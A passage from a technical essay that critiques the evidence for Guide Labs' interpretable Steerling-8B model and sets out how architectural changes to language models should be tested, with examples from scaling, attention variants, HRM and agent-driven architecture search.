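After mid-training, the average was 0.876, but the paper doesn't split this figure between known and unknown concepts. In the example above, concept contribution is 0.79, but the named concepts supply only 3.8 of the 8 points, or 48 per cent. The named share in Steerling-8B could be much higher or lower. The model has three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, and the reconstruction loss trains the unknown ones to capture what the known ones miss.

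Taking absolute values can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the known part contributes 10, the unknown part −9 and the residual 1. Concept contribution is then 0.95, even though the residual is half of the final score of 2. A more direct test would remove the unknown part and the residual from the finished model and measure the loss.

Researchers still have to interpret the unknown concepts after training, much as they would with an SAE's features, which is the problem the design was meant to avoid. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that some of these concepts correspond to British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters.

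The other measures of interpretability are no more conclusive. The table shows how they changed over the three stages of training.

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concepts and tokens, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
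| Overlap of known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The reported concept loss of 0.002 provides very little evidence about whether Steerling-8B detects the right concepts. It is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In Guide Labs' held-out test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022.

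The overlap between known and unknown parts nearly doubled during instruction tuning, which makes it harder to tell which concepts contributed to an output. Guide Labs doesn't know why the overlap grew.

Mistral scored the match between concepts and tokens by rating how well each concept's name fit the tokens that its vector promotes most. The same model had written the tags, scored the clusters and named the concepts, so it may rate its own descriptions too highly. This is less worrying because people endorsed its names in the human study. But Heap and colleagues found that similar automated scores for SAE latents could be almost as high in random networks as in trained ones, so this measure also needs a control, such as having Mistral rate concepts with their names shuffled.

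One of Guide Labs' smaller experiments suggests that the rating does measure something. When the researchers stopped substituting correct labels early in pretraining, the rating stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7. Supervision evidently ties the vectors to their names, but the model's loss and benchmark scores were the same when that tie was much weaker.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

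If predictions don't depend much on the named concepts, adding them may not worsen performance much. Guide Labs measured the effect in next-token predictors and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, it set four compute budgets, trained models of several sizes at each budget to find the lowest loss, and fitted a curve to the results. With ten times the compute, the loss of the next-token models fell by 12.9 per cent without the module and 14.9 per cent with it. For the diffusion models, the figures were 11.5 and 15.3 per cent.

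Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. The curves fit this conclusion, but the steeper fall doesn't show that large models benefit from the module. The module makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B, so it handicaps small models most. The researchers acknowledge this bias.

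The experiment also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude the paper describes. The largest budget was 31 times the smallest for the models with concepts, and 17 times for those without. Steerling-8B extends the range, with about 250 times the compute of the largest small-scale budget. But Guide Labs trained no model of that size without the module, so there is no matched comparison at the scale that matters most.

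The curves are also imprecise. They predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. That 0.11-nat gap is more than twice the improvement from the best attention gate that Qiu and colleagues tested, so the curves could easily miss a moderate growth in the loss the module adds. The fitted limits for unlimited compute are even less certain. For next-token models, the limit was 1.86 nats without the module and 1.19 with it, but the 90 per cent interval for the second figure runs from 0.49 to 1.59.

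Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests, some of them different, for the instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
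| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The paper claims that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of these models, which is fair as an average for the base versions, although it beat two of them and was well behind the other four. After instruction tuning, it scored 26 per cent below the average of the five models tested, whereas its base version scored 10 per cent below the average for the base versions of the same five. The change in tests may explain some of the wider gap.

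These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the concept module, because the models differ in data and training method as well as compute. Some of Steerling-8B's weakness clearly has other causes. Guide Labs masked too much of the text late in pretraining, which lowered MMLU scores, and used little mathematics or code in the pretraining data. Mid-training corrected much of this, raising scores by 17 percentage points on MMLU and 30 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

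### Steering with the concept vectors

Named concepts would be valuable despite some drawbacks if they gave people reliable control over a model. To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, Guide Labs adds that concept's vector to the residual stream at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. To steer away from it, the company subtracts the vector and lowers the scores of tokens that the concept promotes. It doesn't subtract the concept's whole effect on the token scores, because that raises the scores of unrelated tokens. For example, subtracting the whole effect of a concept for academic publishing promoted the word "breakpoints".

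The researchers tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, with the concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
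| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score was no better than the pretrained model achieved with a prompt. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them.

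Guide Labs traced these failures to pretraining, during which the model had never encountered an injected vector. It therefore added four short phases to mid-training, in which it injected concept vectors and trained the model to activate those concepts and produce words typical of them. In a smaller test, adding these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly because the text read better, and general benchmark scores barely changed.

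This result is useful, but it weakens the argument for building concepts in. Giving each concept a vector did not by itself make the model controllable, and training the model to respond to those vectors helped. An ordinary model might respond equally well to such training. The steering test did not include an ordinary model, either with steering vectors extracted after training or with similar training to respond to them, so how much the concept module contributed is unknown.

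Another problem is that Steerling's guarantee of linearity covers only the final output step, while steering injects vectors into earlier layers. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered an ordinary language model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. Adding two vectors that each steered the model towards one task could steer it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way and did not test Steerling-8B. But Guide Labs steers towards several concepts at once by adding their vectors, so it needs to check that the combined vectors have the intended effect.

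Outside groups have published little about how well Steerling-8B works. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested it alongside Qwen 2.5 7B, replacing Steerling-8B's predicted concept scores with chosen values. The paper concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors even when the models' internal representations were nearly perfect. This result is discouraging for medical use, but the paper describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, while Guide Labs places only 8 per cent of them in medicine, so the paper is a questionable guide to what the full list can do.

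### Building concepts in without discovering them first

Language models may not naturally contain human concepts, and Guide Labs' design doesn't need them to. The company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that SAEs and probes search for concepts a model may never have had, so anyone who wants reliable control should design the model for it. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024), the company's chief executive, similarly argues that reverse-engineering trained models has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can dependably steer.

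Madsen and colleagues add that two ordinary models can perform equally well and still work differently inside, so an explanation of one may not hold for the other. If developers fix the list of concepts before training, every model trained with that list at least has the same names to inspect.

Steerling-8B doesn't depend on SAEs finding the true features of older models, so disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds is not an argument against it. A designer may impose a structure that ordinary models lack, provided the new model works well with it.

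But this reply means that the evidence has to come from Steerling-8B itself. A design based on discovered features needs evidence about older models, while this design needs evidence that the model uses its own concepts in the way their names suggest. Fixing the list guarantees that two training runs will both have an entry called "Football", but not that the two vectors do the same job or that either model relies on its vector when it writes about football.

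## How an architectural change should be tested

A case for an architectural change usually makes two claims: that the change improves the model, and that it does so for the reason its designer gives. Take again the designer who builds in a previous-token operation so that attention heads can learn something more useful than fetching the preceding token. Testing both claims takes seven kinds of evidence, in roughly this order:

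| Evidence | For the previous-token operation | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A stated assumption and what it predicts | Before training, the designer writes down that the loss should fall and that previous-token heads should become rarer | The reason |
| A matched comparison with an equally tuned baseline | Models with and without the operation get the same data, computation and tuning effort | The improvement |
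| Repeated seeds | Each model trains several times from different random starts | The improvement |
| A trend over several scales | The comparison covers at least three model sizes | The improvement, in larger models |
| Ablation of the part the explanation credits | The designer retrains without the operation but keeps the extra rescaling step that came with it | The reason |
| A control that keeps the parameters but breaks the structure | The operation fetches the token seven places back instead | The reason |
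| Inspection of the trained model | The designer counts the previous-token heads and checks what the other heads now do | The reason |

Researchers who claim only that the operation works need the comparison, the seeds and the trend, but no theory. They need all seven if they also claim to know why it works, because there has to be an improvement to explain. They have to make the prediction before seeing the results, since people can explain almost any outcome afterwards.

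### Gains that other researchers could not repeat

A published improvement is fairly weak evidence that a change will help in someone else's model. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 published changes in one codebase and compared them with a 223-million-parameter transformer. Most did not meaningfully improve it. The ones that did were mainly small changes (such as a different activation function), changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, and changes invented in the same codebase. This last group suggests that some gains depend on implementation details. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

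Narang and colleagues mostly kept settings such as the learning rate fixed, which could favour the baseline those settings were chosen for. They checked this by tuning the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Early in training, its loss was 2.40 nats, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary transformer. Only two of 25 other configurations improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265. Tuning closed about 60 per cent of the gap, but partly by cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removes most of what makes the design distinctive.

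Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. This is a reasonable requirement for a developer who wants to add the change to an existing model, but it can lead researchers to reject a good design that needs different settings. Allen-Zhu worries about the opposite mistake, where researchers carefully tune their new model but compare it with a poorly tuned baseline they inherited. Researchers can avoid both problems by putting the same effort into tuning each model.

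Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer changes. They tested 19 changes (the paper counts 20, but its list includes the baseline) in 1.2-billion-parameter models and measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Six beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. With 19 tests, some would do so by luck, and after a correction for this only two remained: Softpick, a modified softmax that can give a token a weight of exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalisation steps. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed to train with any of three seeds.

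Even two may be too many. Zhao and colleagues estimated the standard deviation from only three baseline runs and then treated it as known. If they had allowed for the uncertainty in that estimate, HybridNorm's single run at 1.2 billion parameters would not be significant even if it were the only test. Zhao and colleagues also combined an attention gate like that of Qiu and colleagues with a step that rescales queries and keys. The combination scored no better than the rescaling alone, although these runs used only 23 billion tokens.

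Loss can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, validation loss rose by only 2.4 per cent, but average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. Gu and colleagues had found sigmoid attention almost as good as softmax, but mainly by comparing losses. Loss measured early in training is even less reliable. In the experiments of Narang and colleagues, a change called transparent attention matched the baseline's loss an eighth of the way through pretraining. Its final loss was 0.036 nats higher than the baseline's, and it scored 54 on a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 72 for the baseline.

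### A worked example

Suppose the model without the previous-token operation has a *reducible loss* of 0.300 nats. This is the part of the loss that more training computation could eventually remove, leaving only the unpredictability of the text itself. Suppose also that reducible loss is proportional to $C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. In the first comparison, the operation lowers the loss by 0.015 nats. To match it, the ordinary model would need

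$$\left(\frac{0.300}{0.285}\right)^{1/0.15} \approx 1.41$$

times as much computation. A gain equal to 41 per cent more computation would be well worth having.

The designer then tunes the baseline's learning rate as carefully as the new model's, which lowers the baseline's loss by 0.008 nats. The baseline's reducible loss is now 0.292 nats, the new model's gain over it is 0.007 nats, and the same formula gives 1.18. More than half of the apparent benefit came from the baseline's badly chosen learning rate, and the rest is equivalent to about 18 per cent more computation.

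That may still be luck, because runs of the same model with different random seeds end at slightly different losses. Suppose the standard deviation of those losses is 0.003 nats. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.003$, or about 0.0042. If a single pair of runs differs by 0.007 nats, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gain is −0.001 to 0.015 nats. The operation might do slight harm, or it might help as much as over 40 per cent more computation would. Four runs of each model with the same average difference would narrow the interval to 0.003 to 0.011 nats, equivalent to roughly 7 to 30 per cent more computation.

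Few researchers do that many runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes repeated seeds as uncommon in pretraining comparisons at this scale, and cites two comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that ran each method once. But Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that benchmark scores varied widely, even when every run saw the same data in the same order.

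The error bars in papers usually don't include variation between training runs, because they account only for the limited number of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning project, this variation was about twice as large as the usual error bar. The researchers realised they had been reporting differences smaller than they could measure.

When repeating every experiment would take too much compute, researchers can repeat the comparison that matters most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models learn better if they first train on artificial data, such as strings of matching brackets. The experiments at 3 billion parameters used about a trillion tokens, so the researchers added two seeds only for the configuration their conclusions depended on most.

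### Damage that appears only at scale

The benefit of an architectural change should be compared across model sizes in equivalent computation, because a constant percentage saving produces a smaller gain in nats as scale increases. In the worked example, suppose the operation saves 18 per cent of computation at every scale. With ten times the computation, the ordinary model's reducible loss falls from 0.292 to 0.207 nats, and the gain from the operation falls from 0.007 to 0.005. The comparison needs at least three sizes to test for a trend, because a line always fits two points.

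A trend in loss can also hide damage to a particular ability, as the Chinese company MiniMax found with attention. In full attention, every token can attend to every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. MiniMax's earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, was a hybrid that combined full attention with a linear variant that needs much less computation on long texts. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (October 2025), Haohai Sun explained why the next model, M2, went back to full attention in every layer. Small hybrid models had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team then built a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but could not tell whether the test would still predict real performance in an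 even larger model.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives figures for another alternative, in which some attention can reach back only over a limited window of recent tokens.

| Test | Full attention | With windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
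| Translating with the help of material in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

Someone who ran only the first three tests would have adopted the windows. Anyone who changes attention has to work out which abilities the change could plausibly damage, and test those at the input lengths people will use.

The windowed models are weaker evidence about windowed attention in general, because MiniMax made them by further training a model that already had full attention. According to Sun, many heads that retrieve information from far back in the text, including induction heads, form early in training and hardly change later. Keeping full attention for those heads would reduce the damage, but he thinks it is nearly impossible to identify them all in advance. So knowing that induction heads exist was not enough to make the change safe.

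Other results count against a general preference for full attention. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that mixes windowed attention with full attention and uses learned sink scores like those in gpt-oss. This design matched or beat full attention in its developers' tests. MiniMax itself now uses sparse attention in its M3 model. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. A small scoring step picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each group of heads to attend to. The method performed about as well as full attention in a model of 109 billion parameters trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens.

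### Testing the reason

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025, did well on its benchmark, but mostly not for the reason Sapient gave. It has only 27 million parameters and solves ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Its design is inspired by the brain, with one module for slow planning and another for fast, detailed computation. Sapient reported a score of 41 per cent on the public puzzles.

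ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested this explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published that August. It first confirmed that HRM performed well for its size, scoring 32 per cent on hidden puzzles. It then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. Much more of the performance came from an outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in for revision. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

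The hierarchy probably contributes less than 5 points, because HRM used more computation than the transformer and ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), a later study of HRM's internals, treats the model as a single module applied repeatedly, because ablations had shown that the two-module design was not the main cause of its success.

Testing a design choice requires training the changed model from scratch. ARC Prize did this with the replacement instead of disabling a module in the finished HRM. The same approach can show which part of a complicated layer matters. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) started from a Llama 2 model, replaced its attention with Mamba-2 layers and tested their components separately. Adding only a short convolution to ordinary linear attention improved its accuracy, which fits Allen-Zhu's evidence that much of the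 gain from newer recurrent designs comes from local mixing.

Removing a part also removes its parameters and computation, and either could have produced the gain, so a designer also needs a control with the same parts in a deliberately wrong arrangement. If fetching the token seven places back lowers the loss as much as fetching the previous one, the designer's account is wrong, and the operation probably helps by giving the model another path between positions. If the gain falls from 0.007 to 0.001 nats, the choice of token matters. The designer should also compare the control with the plain baseline, since a badly chosen control can harm the model and make the real design look better than it is. The shuffled synonyms in *Conceptizer* were a control of this kind, and a random encoder would be one for CoCoMix.

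Even a successful control doesn't test the designer's assumption about attention heads. Counting the previous-token heads in both models would show whether the operation has replaced them. To show that the freed heads now do something more useful, the designer would need to identify their new functions and measure how much each contributes. Attention weights are enough for the count, but explanations that depend on named features need closer inspection, including a comparison with randomised models.

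*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports that artificial data helped at 3 billion parameters, but attributes the benefit to better retrieval of earlier text, not to early learning of grammar. Someone who accepted the grammatical explanation would choose the wrong data for the next model.

### The bitter lesson

A change that passes all these tests may still hold back larger models later. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, Go and speech recognition, researchers built in what they knew about the problem. This helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and systems based on large-scale search and learning overtook theirs. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only the methods an agent needs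 to discover structure for itself.

Sutton's argument seems to apply directly to interpretability-based designs, which build in what researchers have discovered. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that the successes Sutton cites contain plenty of human design. For example, convolutional networks for images have a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and learning this from data would take vastly more computation. Brooks adds that people who avoid building in knowledge still put their ingenuity into datasets, network designs and training methods, so a fair comparison has to count human effort as well as computation.

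The two are closer than this suggests, since Sutton also mentions convolution as something modern vision systems rightly kept. He mainly objects to built-in content, such as a designer's ideas about objects or space. An attention gate or a short convolution is fairly safe from that objection because it provides an operation that the model learns to use during training. Steerling-8B's list of named concepts is much more open to it. Engram falls between them, since its designers fix how the model finds a row but the row's contents are learned.

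Designers could also reply that their structures come from trained networks rather than from intuitions about how people think. If training keeps producing something, it is probably useful. But a larger model might have found something better, and building in the old solution could make that harder. Even if it doesn't, building in a structure that models reliably learn anyway saves only the computation needed to learn it, which matters less in a longer training run. In either case, the saving in computation should shrink as models grow. The saving from Canon layers hasn't clearly shrunk in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

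### Whether automated search makes explanation unnecessary

There is good evidence that AI agents can find a better layer by testing many designs, which may make it seem pointless to ask why one works. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a search by 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra but given different scientific backgrounds in their instructions. The agents trained and evaluated 63 designs with about 150 million parameters. The best one adds a vector to the matrix that Gated DeltaNet-2, a recurrent design, uses as its memory. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category of test, with a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text (15.74 compared with 16.05).

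Searching over many changes makes the statistical problems worse, however. Suppose 63 changes have no effect, and each gets one training run, with the same standard deviation across seeds as in the worked example, 0.003 nats. On average, the best of them will look about 0.007 nats better than the baseline, which is as large as the whole gain in that example. According to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, a LessWrong post, the improvements that agents found in Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project included changes to the random seed.

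The retrieval lead of the agents' best design shrank in a similar way. In the quick test that guided the search, its accuracy was 50 per cent, against 29 per cent for Gated DeltaNet-2. It led by 4 points in the full evaluation of the same small models, and by 0.4 points at 1.3 billion parameters. Differences between the tests may explain part of the drop, but choosing the winner by its score on the quick test would also make its lead shrink in later tests. Liu and colleagues found that the search objective mattered too. Rewarding only language modelling produced a design with much lower perplexity on one of two datasets but worse retrieval and common-sense reasoning.

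In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent run about 100 experiments on an image-recognition model, keeping each change only if it beat the current best. This rule pushed the agent towards small, safe changes, and a single early idea produced about 80 per cent of the improvement on one benchmark. The agent also carried choices made for small models over to larger ones. The company Prime Intellect ran newer models as research agents without internet access and found that they differed widely in how well they interpreted noisy results. None of its runs produced a fundamentally new method.

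Developers therefore have less need of an explanation to find a design that works at a small scale, as the search that produced Primer had already suggested. But a developer cannot train 63 candidates at the size of a frontier model, and has to predict from small runs which one will still help. A tested explanation of why a design works helps with that prediction, because the developer can use it to work out under what conditions the gain should persist and which abilities to check. Agents can also make such explanations easier to test. Liu and colleagues already require each proposal to include a result that would count against it, and an agent that can build a new layer can also build a control in which that layer is deliberately broken.

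### When auditing justifies a worse model

Some designers accept a higher loss so that people can inspect or control the model. Suppose an ordinary model has a reducible loss of 0.285 nats and a more inspectable one has 0.300, so the second needs 41 per cent more computation to match the first. A hospital that must show that its model ignores a patient's ethnicity might readily accept that, but the developer of a writing assistant probably wouldn't. The extra computation is justified only if researchers cannot get the same assurance with less computation by applying the best probes and other tools to the ordinary model after training.

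It is especially important to test whether a design's compute overhead grows with scale. A design that needs 10 per cent more compute in a small model but ten times more in a frontier model would be unavailable where auditors may need it most. A design that needs much more compute at every scale can still be useful in research, as weight-sparse transformers are.

A change meant to make a model inspectable needs evidence about why it works, which is optional for a change that only lowers the loss. The designer has to show that the visible part of the model contributes to the decision in the way its label suggests. Benchmark scores can't show this, and neither can an exact breakdown of the output if the model could have produced the same output by another route. The designer has to block the alternative routes and measure what the model can still do, then change the visible part alone and check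 that behaviour changes as the label implies. The designer also has to repeat both tests after fine-tuning, which can teach a model to route information around the visible part.

The change also has to help auditors. Researchers could train 20 models of each design, give half of each set a hidden flaw, such as a preference for one company's products, and ask auditors who don't know which models are flawed to find them. Auditors of the ordinary models should get the best available tools and the same amount of time. If auditors find eight of the ten flawed ordinary models and nine of the ten flawed inspectable ones, with similar numbers of false alarms, the difference is too small to justify 41 per cent more computation. If the figures are three and nine, the extra computation may well be justified. Auditors who trust a display that doesn't reflect the model's decisions may stop looking for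 problems, so the study should include flaws that the inspectable design's labels don't cover.
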